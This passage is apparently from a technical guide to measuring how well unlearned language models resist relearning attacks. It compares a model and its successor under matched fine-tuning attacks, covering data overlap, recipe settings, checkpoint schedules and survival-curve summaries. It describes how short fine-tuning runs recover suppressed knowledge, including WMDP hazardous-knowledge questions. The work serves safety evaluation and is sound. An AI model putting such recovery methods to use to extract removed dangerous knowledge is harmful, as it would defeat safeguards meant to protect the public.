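Singh and colleagues call this strong resistance, and recovery does look far lower than Deeb and Roger found, though the models and question formats differ. But the answers are names, dates and places that a model would rarely guess, so most of the nine recovered answers were probably still in the weights. An attack that stopped after 200 steps would have missed two thirds of them.

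Attack data on the same topic as the evaluation questions may contain none of the answers. BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), grades relearning text by how close it is to the removed subject. For Harry Potter, the closest text describes the characters, the middle grade covers wizards and magic in general, and the lowest is "Lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin filler text. The scores below are ROUGE-L recall against the original model's answers, for models unlearned with gradient ascent.

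| Removed subject | Before attack | Close text | Middle text | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Dangerous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to be greater when the text is more relevant. They also write that every kind of text raised the score, but the filler lowered it on the questions about famous people for all three unlearning methods they tested.

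Yoon and colleagues dispute the role of relevance. BLUR trained on each text for one epoch, so longer texts received more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the closest text's advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler did about as well as the character descriptions.

This rerun also has weaknesses. Taking the best score reached during relearning favours whichever curve fluctuates most. ROUGE-L scores also rise with familiar phrasing, not only with correct facts. In an example from Singh and colleagues, "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 against a reference sentence that names Paris. Some of the filler's apparent recovery may therefore be only a return to normal sentences.

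Hu, Kale and colleagues say that they kept the answers out of BLUR's Harry Potter text, but Yoon and colleagues found that it fully or partly answered five of ten trivia questions from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues chose those ten questions themselves. However, the sample of BLUR's evaluation questions that they reprint includes one about Harry's birthday, which the text gives.

The remaining kind of overlap is sentence form, which Yoon and colleagues consider the main driver of recovery. They measure it by counting the single-character edits d needed to turn one string into another:

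similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

A filter based on edit-distance similarity would discard a harmless question and keep a sentence that leaks the answer. Turning "What is Harry Potter's birthday?" (32 characters) into the same question about Frodo Baggins (33 characters) takes 12 edits, so their similarity is 1 − 12/33 = 0.64, although the Frodo question reveals nothing about Harry. The sentence in BLUR's text that gives Harry's birthday has 84 characters, so its similarity to the Harry question can't exceed 0.38.

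On TOFU, the target questions asked for the full names of removed authors. Questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the targets, compared with 0.23 for other questions about the removed authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the other questions about the removed authors recovered nothing, while training on the name questions brought back forgotten names within a few steps. The score required the exact full name, so familiar phrasing can't explain the result.

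Yoon and colleagues think unlearning mostly suppressed the stock opening of the answer and left the name fairly intact. When they supplied that opening and let the unlearned model finish the sentence, it gave the correct name about 90 percent of the time. Training on other authors' names probably restores the opening, and the model then completes it with the correct name.

Their attempt to extend this to WMDP is less convincing. They unlearned passages about an enzyme called ACE, then compared two attack texts. The first copied the sentences of the removed passages but replaced the key terms with nonsense, and the second copied the form of the evaluation questions. The first text recovered far more, which they attribute to sentence form. But it also kept the name ACE and a reference to "male" cells, which is part of the answer to one of the five questions. The second text left out the subject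 entirely.

Singh and colleagues' data suggest that topic still matters. They attacked models with 600 steps on either general-knowledge questions or the retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as the Apollo missions. For JensUn after its standard 200 unlearning steps, accuracy on the removed questions was 3 percent after the general-knowledge attack and 23 percent after the retain-set attack. For RMU, the figures were 14 and 24 percent. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the retain questions also imitate the style of the removed ones.

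For a paired comparison, the attack set should exclude duplicates and paraphrases of the evaluation questions, as well as the facts they test. It can share their topic and form as long as this gives away no answers. This similarity is useful because it can make the attack stronger, and an attack too weak to recover anything from either A or B would show no difference between them.

### The successor's head start

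The update data also matter when comparing two versions, because only B was trained on them. They may contain evaluation facts, attack facts, or text in the same form as the removed material. No published study seems to check update data against both the attack set and the evaluation set, so the check described here is a proposal.

Deeb and Roger's definition helps to explain why such a check is worth the trouble. Suppose the update data carry no information about an answer Y beyond what version A already holds. Version B is then the result of processing version A, and processing cannot create information:

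I(θ_B; Y) ≤ I(θ_A; Y)

This is the data-processing inequality from information theory. If an attack recovers more answers from B than from A, by more than chance would explain, the extra facts were already in A and the update made them easier to reach. If the update data contain Y, the inequality no longer has to hold, and B may have learned the answer from that data. The developer then needs to filter the update data, rather than improve the unlearning as they would for knowledge hidden in A.

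An update can reintroduce removed facts in ways that are easy to miss. If developers train on synthetic text from the original model, that text may contain the facts. Merging in a model that never went through unlearning can have the same effect.

Each kind of overlap distorts the comparison differently:

| Overlap | Effect on the comparison | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack set and evaluation set | Both versions learn the answers, and the gap between them may vanish | Remove the shared facts from the attack set |
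| Update data and evaluation set | B already knows the answers | Score these questions separately |
| Update data and attack set | B has already been through part of the attack | Replace the shared attack facts |
| Update data and the form of the removed text | The update may have revived hidden answers in B | Keep the questions and record the overlap |

Overlap between the update data and the attack set can bias the result in either direction. B's curve may start higher because training on those facts has already undone some of the suppression. But B also makes fewer errors on the attack examples, so they change its weights less and its curve may climb more slowly. If the update text was harmless and resembled the attack set only in form, but still revived hidden answers, then the update weakened the removal, and the comparison should count that against B.

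Checking the sets two at a time can still miss a leak. Suppose the attack set includes a statement that TOFU's Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wrote "Promise by the Seine", and the update data include a statement that "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan" have the same author, without naming him. Neither statement alone identifies who wrote "Le Petit Sultan", but B was trained on both and could combine them, while A was trained on only the attack set of the two sets.

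A three-way check could run as follows:

1. List the removed facts, delete duplicates, and keep together any facts from which a reader could work out one another. Assign each group to either the attack set or the evaluation set.
2. Search the update data for passages that contain both the subject and the answer of any listed fact, allowing for different spellings.
3. Search again with embeddings to find paraphrases, and read the pairs just below the cut-off.
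4. Replace any attack facts that turn up. Label the evaluation facts that turn up "taught" and the others "clean".
5. Take a model that never knew the removed facts, train it on the update data and then on the attack set, and score it on the clean questions. A score well above guessing points to a leak that the searches missed.

The final step would catch the "Le Petit Sultan" leak, but it is practical only for invented facts or small models.

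In an invented example, A answers 63 of 157 evaluation questions correctly after the attack and B answers 75, a gap of nearly 8 percentage points. The search finds 17 taught questions, of which A answers 7 correctly and B answers 16. On the 140 questions labeled clean, the scores are 56 and 59, a gap of about 2 points. Nine of B's twelve extra correct answers therefore come from questions that its update data covered. The developer should report those nine as well, since someone looking for dangerous knowledge can use it regardless of how B acquired it.

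### When the update data are secret

An outside tester will rarely see the update data, and without it they can't tell whether B learned the facts from new data or held them all along. They can still find out whether the same attack gets more of the removed knowledge out of B than out of A, which may be all a customer or regulator needs to know.

The result is easier to interpret if the attack recovers no more unlearned knowledge from B than from A. Most kinds of overlap would have increased recovery from B, so hidden overlap is unlikely to explain this result. However, the developer may have trained B to refuse the evaluation questions, or the update data may have covered the attack set and made the attack less effective.

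The tester can partly get around the secrecy by using private facts. Before the unlearning, the tester invents some facts similar to the random birthdays and never publishes them. The developer trains the original model on these facts, then removes them along with everything else being unlearned. If the attack later recovers more of them from B than from A, new data are unlikely to explain the difference, unless the developer reused the old training files. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because Deeb and Roger's corrected results suggest that some methods remove fine-tuned facts more thoroughly than pretrained ones. The developer also has to cooperate before the unlearning, so this method cannot be used on models that have already been unlearned.

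A developer who won't share the update data might still search them for the evaluation questions and publish the number of matches. To keep the questions private too, the tester could convert short runs of words from them into hashes, codes that are hard to turn back into text, and the developer could compare these with hashes of the update data. This would miss paraphrases, because hashes match only when the wording is identical.

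### Reusing an evaluation set

A developer who releases a new version every few months will want to keep the same evaluation set so that the results are comparable, but the set becomes less reliable with use. Anyone who tests a hosted model sends the questions to the company that runs it, and the company may later train on its logs. Public sets such as TOFU and WMDP are even more exposed, because a developer who collects web pages for an update could include them by accident.

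Using an evaluation set to choose between updates makes its scores less reliable, even if no question leaks. Suppose a developer prepares ten equally good updates, attacks each one and releases the version with the lowest recovered accuracy. If the errors in the ten scores are independent, the chosen version's score will understate its true recovered accuracy by about one and a half standard errors. Repairs cause a similar problem. If a developer finds that B has regained 30 facts and unlearns those 30 again, the next version will do well on them whether or not it still holds the many other facts that the evaluation set was meant to represent.

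A reserve of unused questions would help, but it would run out quickly. A pool of 785 questions, the size of WMDP-Deduped, would be enough for a fixed attack set of 157 and a fresh evaluation set of 157 for each of four releases. The tester would have to keep the attacked copies of A to test them on the fresh questions too.

Scoring both versions on old and fresh questions would show whether the old set still gives a valid comparison. Suppose that, after the attack, A correctly answers 40 percent of the old questions and 41 percent of the fresh ones, while B correctly answers 25 percent of the old and 43 percent of the fresh. B looks much safer than A only on the questions that the developer could have seen.

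## Running the same attack on both versions

The attack is an ordinary fine-tuning run, and most of the effort goes into making sure that the two runs differ only in the model they start from. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) compared unlearning methods by fine-tuning each unlearned model on the same 40 of 400 forgotten TOFU examples, in batches of four, for 64 steps, with the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and learning rate. They then scored the models on all 400 examples, including the 40 used in the attack, so a paired comparison can reuse their setup but needs a separate evaluation set.

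### The procedure

The tester needs both versions, the attack set, the evaluation set, a short test of general ability, a training recipe, a list of seeds and a list of steps at which to pause. The proposed procedure is:

1. Take the next seed. Use it to draw the order of the attack examples and the starting values of the adapter, and save both to files.
2. Load a fresh copy of version A, attach the saved adapter and score the model before any training.
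3. Train on the examples in the saved order. At each listed step, pause and ask all the evaluation and general-ability questions. Store every answer with its version, seed, step and question number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh copy of version B and the same two files.
5. Return to step 1 until the seeds run out.

Saving the files is safer than relying on the seed alone. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers but not how the program uses them. If B has one more layer than A, the program draws extra numbers for that layer's adapter, which changes every later draw. Pausing for evaluation can cause the same problem if the evaluation code shares a random number generator with training.

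If the tester stores each version's answer to every question, they can see which facts came back and later exclude questions that turn out to appear in the update data. Total scores aren't enough, because two versions can each answer 40 questions correctly with only 25 in common.

### Settings that have to be equal

| Setting | What could go wrong if it differs |
| --- | --- |
| Attack examples and their order | One version gets more useful examples, or gets them sooner |
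| Loss | One run trains on the answers alone, the other on questions and answers |
| Optimiser | Every step has a different size and direction |
| Learning-rate schedule | The same number of steps amounts to more training for one version |
| Batch size | One version makes more passes through the attack set |
| Trainable parameters | One attack reaches layers that the other leaves alone |
| Adapter initialisation | The runs head in different directions from the start |
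| Numerical precision | Coarse rounding erases small weight changes in one run |
| Training software | Libraries differ in their defaults, such as how they limit large steps |
| Prompt template | One version sees the questions in an unfamiliar form |
| Decoding | One version's answers contain more randomness |

Some of these settings interact. Tang and Khanna's 64 steps in batches of four make 6.4 passes through 40 examples, and the same number of steps in batches of eight would double that. Many schedules also lower the learning rate towards zero by the last planned step, so the first 50 steps of a 500-step run are a stronger attack than a complete 50-step run. A tester who decides to extend an attack therefore has to rerun it on both versions from the beginning.

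Whether a relearning attack works at all can depend on the optimiser. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats one attack with several optimisers at the same learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, recovered nothing from any model. Adafactor, a memory-saving optimiser, severely damaged the general ability of every model. SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW, the usual choice for language models, so it probably recovered nothing because the shared learning rate was too low for it.

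The paper disregards settings under which no model's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, because an attack that recovers nothing can't be used to rank defences. A paired comparison needs a similar check. Before attacking A or B, the tester could try the recipe on a model known to hide the knowledge, such as one with shallow gradient-ascent unlearning.

*Spectral Unlearning* appears to run its relearning test with AdamW on some of the models it compares and with another optimiser, SOAP, on the rest. The SOAP attacks recovered less of the forgotten text. The optimiser may account for some of that difference, and the experiment can't show how much.

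Randomness in the answers is easier to remove. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models then fulfilled. They scored answers at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0.7, repeated tests of the same model gave different scores, which generally varied more after fine-tuning. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so only differences between the training runs remain. A paired comparison should therefore use temperature zero for its main scores.

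Using the same marking program on both versions can still favour one of them. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that alter a model's weights or internal signals, tested a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened with TAR. The prompt for a multiple-choice exam asked for the letter of an answer, but 22 percent of this copy's responses didn't include one, and often wrote out the option instead. The undefended model always gave a letter. The marking program counted the missing letters as errors. When a language model marked the same responses, the hardened copy's score rose from 18 to 24 percent. An update that changes B's answering style could similarly make it look as if it had forgotten more, so somebody should read a sample of raw answers from both versions.

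### The same recipe or the same weight change

Two attacks can be "identical" because they follow the same recipe or because they make the same change to the weights. Let Δ_A be the total weight change that the recipe produces when it starts from A, and Δ_B the change when it starts from B. The procedure above compares

A + Δ_A with B + Δ_B

The alternative is to run one attack, record its weight change Δ, and add that to both versions:

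A + Δ with B + Δ

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a recorded change in this way to train models that resist relearning, and the idea also applies to testing. With an adapter, the recorded change is the product of its two matrices after training minus their product before training, with the result multiplied by a fixed scaling constant.

The same examples and the same seed still give different weight changes because each training step depends on the current weights. Picture a model with a single weight. The removed answer is fully back when the weight reaches 1, and each attack step closes a tenth of the remaining distance. A starts at 0, and the update has moved B to 0.5. After 20 steps:

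- A has moved by 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, and stands at 0.88.
- B has moved by half as much, 0.44, and stands at 0.94.
- If the tester adds A's recorded change to B instead, B lands at 1.38, well past the target.

Training A and B with the same recipe leaves B closer to the removed answer than A. If the same weight change is applied to both instead, B overshoots the answer and ends further away than A, which makes it look more resistant. An attacker who trained B would not cause this overshoot, because the training steps shrink as the answer comes back.

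Real optimisers add to the divergence. AdamW scales each step by a running record of earlier gradients, so a difference in the first few steps carries over into later ones. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, though the effect faded quickly as training went on. A relearning attack starts from a trained model, so its paths may be less sensitive than those of a new network. The tester can check this by attacking A twice with the same files. Any gap between those two runs comes from rounding and hardware, so a gap of that size between A and B is not evidence that the two models respond differently to the attack.

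Adding A's change to B is still useful for diagnosis. If S stands for recovered accuracy, the difference between the versions splits into two parts:

S(B + Δ_B) − S(A + Δ_A) = [S(B + Δ_A) − S(A + Δ_A)] + [S(B + Δ_B) − S(B + Δ_A)]

The first bracket holds the weight change constant and isolates the effect of starting from B. The other shows what the attack gains by adapting to B. Suppose A answers 40 questions after its attack, B answers 42 with A's change added, and B answers 60 after its own attack. Of the 20 extra answers, 2 come from the new starting point and 18 from a route that training found only in B. (The split would come out differently if the tester recorded the change on B and added it to A.)

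The conclusion should rest on the same-recipe comparison, because an attacker who has B will train B directly. To compute Δ_A, they would also need A, and then A + Δ_A would already give them whatever that attack recovers. The closest real case is a user who finds an adapter file made for A and tries it on B. If it works badly, they can continue training.

A determined attacker would also adjust the settings to each version, which raises the separate question of whether equal settings are fair.

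### Successors that the tester cannot match exactly

Some updates change things the recipe depends on. The tester can then hold only part of the attack constant and has to draw a narrower conclusion.

A new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, is a fairly mild complication. The tester can keep the same text, the same order and the same number of examples per step. But training software usually averages the loss over pieces, so cutting the text differently will make some words count for more in B than in A. Packing several examples into one fixed-length sequence would also give the versions different numbers of examples per step, so the tester should turn it off. Scores based on the probability of each piece are no longer comparable, but the accuracy of the written answers still is. The new tokenizer alone may cause a gap of a few steps between the curves,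 but a large gap in recovered answers would be hard to explain that way.

A new chat template changes the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Each version probably works best with its own template, which is also what an attacker would use. The tester could run the comparison once with each version's own template and once with a plain format for both. If B comes out worse in only one of these comparisons, the conclusion holds only for that format.

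Changing the architecture or size weakens the comparison more. The tester can still use the same text, order, batch size and questions, but weight changes recorded on A can't be applied to B, and the same adapter settings no longer make the attacks equal. If B's weight matrices are half as wide as A's, an adapter of the same rank is twice as large relative to the matrix. The tester can match the rank or the relative size, but not both, and a learning rate that suits one size may work poorly for the other.

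Smaller models may also recover less simply because they are less capable. Hossain and colleagues compared two Qwen3 models after attacks meant to make them comply with harmful requests. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. These attacks targeted refusals rather than removed knowledge, but a tester could similarly mistake a smaller successor's weaker capabilities for stronger removal. The comparison can still show that an attack recovers less from B, but it can't easily show that the update made the removal stronger.

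If B is a quantized copy, the attacker usually can't train its weights directly, because rounding cancels small weight updates. The usual solution is to freeze the rounded weights and train an adapter at higher precision, as Fraser and colleagues did with models loaded at 4 bits. The tester should then attack A through an adapter with the same shape and starting values, even if A could be fully fine-tuned. The tester should also keep both adapters separate from the model weights during scoring, since merging B's adapter and rounding again could erase part of the attack.

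The rounding of the frozen weights is then the only planned difference, so the comparison is a good test of what quantization did. However, it covers only adapter attacks. An attacker with enough memory can copy B's rounded values into a 16-bit format and train all of them. Testing that attack requires another pair of runs, with full fine-tuning on both versions.

The comparison is weakest when outsiders can reach the model only through a fine-tuning service, because the provider chooses the optimiser and the trainable parameters and may change them without notice. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through such a service, but put those results in an appendix because the lack of control and transparency made them hard to compare directly with those from the open models.

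An outside tester can at least upload the same file for both versions, set the same options where the service offers any, and ask the same questions. Alternating the jobs (A, B, A, B) over a few days would help reveal a change in the service, if A is still available. If the service returns only finished models, the tester must buy a separate run for each point on the curve, and each run may have its own learning-rate schedule. The result shows what a customer could recover through that service at that time. If the attack recovers less from B, the weights may have improved, or the provider may have started to filter the training data.

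### When to pause and what else to measure

Relearning can restore knowledge within a few steps. In the name-list experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues, the most frequent pair came back almost entirely within ten steps, so a tester who scored the model only every 20 steps would have found the pair missing at one check and almost fully recovered at the next.

Tang and Khanna scored their models after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. One common unlearning method had lost 53 percent of its effect by step 32. Their own addition slowed the recovery, but the curves with and without it converged within the 64 steps. Scoring the models only at the end would have shown little difference between them, even though they recovered at quite different speeds.

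Doubling the interval keeps the number of scoring points low but leaves large gaps later. If A recovers at step 40 and B at step 60, both first appear as recovered at step 64. Li, Tao and colleagues scored an 891-step run at 24 points, which were close together at the start and then 50 steps apart. For a 64-step attack, the tester could similarly double the interval up to step 16 and then score every 8 steps, which gives 12 scoring points. With 157 evaluation questions, two versions and five seeds, the total is 18,840 answers, most of them short.

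General ability should also be measured at each of these points, because an attack can break the model it is meant to unlock. When Hossain and colleagues chose attack settings only to maximise harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro from 59 to 18 percent. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's original score by no more than a tenth. A paired comparison could set the same limit in advance and record the step at which each version crosses it. If B collapses at step 40, its flat curve afterwards is not evidence of resistance, but the results from its first 39 steps are still usable.

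The model may also have been damaged before the attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the forgotten WMDP questions rose by about 27 percentage points in the version unlearned with RMU. Versions whose general behaviour had already collapsed recovered little, and without a separate measure of general ability they would have looked the most secure.

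The general test can be small; Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the loss on Wikipedia text, which needs no written answers. To compare unlearning methods, that paper attacks a copy of the model saved after every epoch, then compares only the copies that had similar loss and nearly equal accuracy before the attack. A developer who kept intermediate copies of B could also attack each of them, and might find when during the update the removal began to weaken.

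Neither test shows whether a model can still learn something new, since a model can keep its old abilities while learning slowly. Testing its ability to learn requires separate control runs.

### The record for a second laboratory

According to Hossain and colleagues, unreliable testing has already led to contested and overturned conclusions about resistance to tampering. To repeat a paired comparison, another laboratory would need:

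- the weights of A and B, and an account of the update that turned one into the other
- the attack and evaluation examples as the models received them, with the training order
- the seeds and the saved starting values of each adapter
- the complete configuration, including values that the software filled in by default
- the software versions, hardware and numerical precision
- the prompt templates, the decoding settings and the program that marked the answers
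- every raw answer at every scoring point
- all pilot runs, crashed runs and abandoned recipes
- the recovery threshold and the margin, with evidence of when the tester fixed them

A tester who works with dangerous knowledge can't publish all of this. They could share the sensitive files with a vetted laboratory and publish hashes of them, so others can later confirm that nobody swapped the files.

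The second laboratory should first measure the scores before any training. These depend only on the weights, prompts, decoding and marking, so at temperature zero they should match the original scores almost exactly. If they don't, there is no point in running the attack until the cause is known.

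## Measuring the two relearning curves

A paired run produces two lists of scores, one for each version. To compare the versions, testers usually reduce each list to a single number. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can lead to different conclusions about which version is safer, even if one curve lies above the other for the whole attack.

### Four summaries

Let a(t) be accuracy on the evaluation set after t attack steps, T the last step of the attack, and c a threshold fixed in advance.

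| Summary | Formula | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered accuracy | a(T) | How quickly the knowledge came back |
| Gain from the start | a(T) − a(0) | Knowledge already visible before the attack |
| Steps to recovery | Smallest t with a(t) ≥ c | Everything after the threshold |
| Mean accuracy | Area under the curve from 0 to T, divided by T | Whether the curve started high or rose fast |

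The tester finds the area by joining neighbouring checkpoints with straight lines. An interval from step s to step u then adds (u − s) · (a(s) + a(u)) / 2 to the area.

Very different attacks can have the same mean accuracy, as when one curve stays at 45 percent and another climbs in a straight line from 25 to 65 percent. Recovered accuracy can also understate the danger if the attack runs too long and accuracy is measured only at the end. Hu, Fu and colleagues' attack on TOFU became less successful after 40 steps, and a real attacker would keep the best copy of the model instead of the last one.

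Gain is the easiest of the four to misread. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, collapsed models gained little from relearning. Models that unlearning had barely changed also showed almost no gain, because they still had their knowledge and so had little to relearn. A developer who saw only the gains could wrongly conclude that unlearning had removed the knowledge from these models.

Some papers report even less. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tunes each unlearned model on the forget set for one epoch with one seed, then reports a combined score before and after, and the percentage drop. Drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.4 are both 33 percent, and these numbers don't show whether the drop took five steps or the whole epoch.

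### One pair of curves, two verdicts

Suppose the evaluation set consists of questions with four options, so guessing scores 25 percent, and the original model answered 70 percent correctly before unlearning. The tester attacks both versions for 200 steps and gets these invented scores:

| Attack step | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27% | 31% |
| 10 | 29% | 38% |
| 25 | 34% | 46% |
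| 50 | 41% | 51% |
| 100 | 48% | 53% |
| 200 | 52% | 54% |

Recovered accuracy is 52 percent for A and 54 percent for B. The gains are 52 − 27 = 25 points for A and 54 − 31 = 23 points for B.

For steps to recovery, the tester has set the threshold at 47.5 percent, halfway between chance and the original accuracy. A crosses it between steps 50 and 100, and B between steps 25 and 50. Straight lines between the checkpoints give

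A: 50 + 50 · (47.5 − 41) / (48 − 41) ≈ 96 steps

B: 25 + 25 · (47.5 − 46) / (51 − 46) ≈ 33 steps

For mean accuracy, the five intervals add up as follows:

A: (280 + 472.5 + 937.5 + 2,225 + 5,000) / 200 ≈ 44.6 percent

B: (345 + 630 + 1,212.5 + 2,600 + 5,350) / 200 ≈ 50.7 percent

| Summary | A | B | Safer version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered accuracy | 52% | 54% | A, by 2 points |
| Gain from the start | 25 points | 23 points | B, by 2 points |
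| Steps to recovery | 96 | 33 | A, which takes about three times as long |
| Mean accuracy | 44.6% | 50.7% | A, by 6.1 points |

The attack brought back less in B than in A, but it succeeded three times as fast on B. A developer who wants to release B could truthfully cite the first result and a critic the second. B scores higher than A at every checkpoint, so the attack brought back less in B only because B started higher.

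Even two summaries that favour A can lead to different decisions. If the developer accepts a successor that is at most 5 points worse, B passes on recovered accuracy (2 points worse) but fails on mean accuracy (6.1 points worse), before any allowance for random variation between runs. A tester who picks the summary after seeing the curves can in effect choose whether B passes, so they should name one main summary before the first attack, set the margin in that summary's units, and publish the other three summaries alongside the full curves.

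Which measure to name depends on who might make the model relearn the knowledge. Someone who has downloaded the weights can easily run another 63 steps, so recovered accuracy probably matters most. A customer who briefly fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose may never get past the first 50 steps, where A and B differ most, so steps to recovery or mean accuracy suits that case better.

### Steps to recovery and the threshold

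Researchers were measuring relearning time before anyone tried to unlearn large language models. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) made small image classifiers forget either a whole class or a hundred of its pictures. They then retrained the classifiers for 50 epochs at a constant learning rate and recorded the first epoch at which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. Two simple forgetting methods, reversing the gradient and training on random labels, had looked good when judged by the classifiers' errors. But classifiers treated with either method relearned the forgotten pictures very quickly, so the methods had removed little of the information.

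The measure has changed little since then. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, still defines relearning time as the number of epochs needed to restore performance on the forgotten data. Some studies counted seconds instead, so their results depend on the hardware.

The threshold affects the result more than its usual one-line description would suggest. On the curves above, other choices give:

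| Threshold | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 13 steps | 0 steps |
| 40% | 46 steps | 14 steps |
| 47.5% | 96 steps | 33 steps |
| 50% | 150 steps | 45 steps |
| 53% | Never | 100 steps |

With a threshold of 30 percent, B counts as recovered before the attack begins, while with one of 53 percent, A never recovers, though it ends only one point short. Small scoring errors also shift the crossing point more when the threshold is high. Around 47.5 percent, A gains 7 points in 50 steps, so a one-point error moves the crossing by about 7 steps. Above 48 percent, A gains only 4 points in 100 steps, so the same error moves it by 25 steps. A good threshold lies where both curves are likely to be steep, which the tester can estimate from a trial attack on another unlearned model.

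The halfway point has a convenient meaning for multiple-choice questions. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / 4

The original model's 70 percent then corresponds to knowing 60 percent of the answers, and 47.5 percent corresponds to knowing 30 percent. The threshold therefore marks the point at which half of the old knowledge is back. (Real models can often rule out a wrong option or two, so this is only approximate.)

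Measuring how many steps each version needs to reach a fixed accuracy is closer to what an attacker wants, which is a model that can answer the questions. If each version must instead make the same gain over its own starting accuracy, a small change in that gain can reverse which one relearns faster. To gain 22 points, A needs 125 steps and B needs 100, but to gain 23 points, A needs 150 and B needs 200. A fixed accuracy avoids this problem.

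Noise can also make recovery look faster than it is, because steps to recovery depends on the *first* time the curve reaches the threshold. With 157 questions, a score near 47.5 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, so one lucky checkpoint can end the count early. Scoring the model more often makes this more likely, so the tester needs to use the same checkpoints for both versions. The tester could also require the score to reach the threshold again at the next checkpoint, if they adopt that rule before the attack.

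### Runs that never reach the threshold

Some attacks end before accuracy reaches the threshold. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that its recovery time is known only to be longer than the attack. Golatkar and colleagues' 50-epoch limit could also have produced censored runs, since a classifier whose loss was still above the threshold at epoch 50 would have had no measured relearning time.

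The tempting solution is to average the runs that did recover. Suppose the tester attacks each version with five seeds for 200 steps and finds these invented recovery times:

| Version | Steps to recovery in each run | Mean of the recovered runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80, 100, 140, never, never | 107 |
| B | 60, 95, 125, 150, 170 | 120 |

A recovers sooner than B on this average, but the average excludes A's two best runs, in which it resisted the whole attack. All of B's runs count because B recovered in every one. This method excludes more of a version's best results the more often that version resists the whole attack.

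A survival curve keeps every run. Medical researchers use such curves to plot the share of patients still alive at each point in a study. Here, the curve S(t) shows the share of runs that have not yet recovered by step t:

| Step | A, not yet recovered | B, not yet recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 100% | 80% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 130 | 60% | 40% |
| 160 | 40% | 20% |
| 200 | 40% | 0% |

The area under this curve up to step 200 is the restricted mean, the average number of steps that a run lasts without recovering, counted only up to the limit. If every run lasts the full 200 steps, the tester can get it by entering 200 for each run that never recovered:

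A: (80 + 100 + 140 + 200 + 200) / 5 = 144 steps

B: (60 + 95 + 125 + 150 + 170) / 5 = 120 steps

The restricted mean now puts A and B in the correct order. It doesn't estimate how long A would take to recover in a longer attack, where recovery could take 210 steps or 2,000. It also depends on the limit. With a limit of 150 steps, A scores 124 and B scores 116, so the gap would have been only a third as large in this shorter attack.

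Runs that end early for unrelated reasons need a little more care. If a machine fails at step 120, the run still shows that the model had not recovered by then. The usual estimate, called Kaplan–Meier after its inventors, lets the run count until it stops:

S(t) = product over recovery times tᵢ up to t of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of runs still going just before step tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that recover at that step. Suppose one of A's two unrecovered runs had crashed at step 120. Three runs have not recovered after step 100, but the crash leaves only two still going at step 140, when one of them recovers. S(t) then falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.3. The crash lowers the restricted mean from 144 to 138 steps.

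This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the model was to recovering. That is usually true of a hardware failure, but not of stopping because the attack has broken the model, since the same training that breaks a model may also stop it from recovering. The tester could count a broken model as unrecovered up to the limit, because an attacker would have no use for it, and report the number of such runs separately.

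### Unequal starts

Subtracting the starting scores is a natural way to compare two curves that start at different heights. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) do this in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* for their own method, DareU, and several others. DareU uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for answers that a classifier does not trace back to the forget set. To test relearning, they fine-tuned unlearned copies of Llama-2-7B on the forgotten TOFU questions and plotted the gain in ROUGE-L recall, so every curve starts at zero.

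The actual starting scores were far apart. The original model scored 0.908, which leaves each method a different amount of room to climb:

| Model | Score before relearning | Room below the original model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.381 | 0.527 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.501 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.622 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.880 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.908 |

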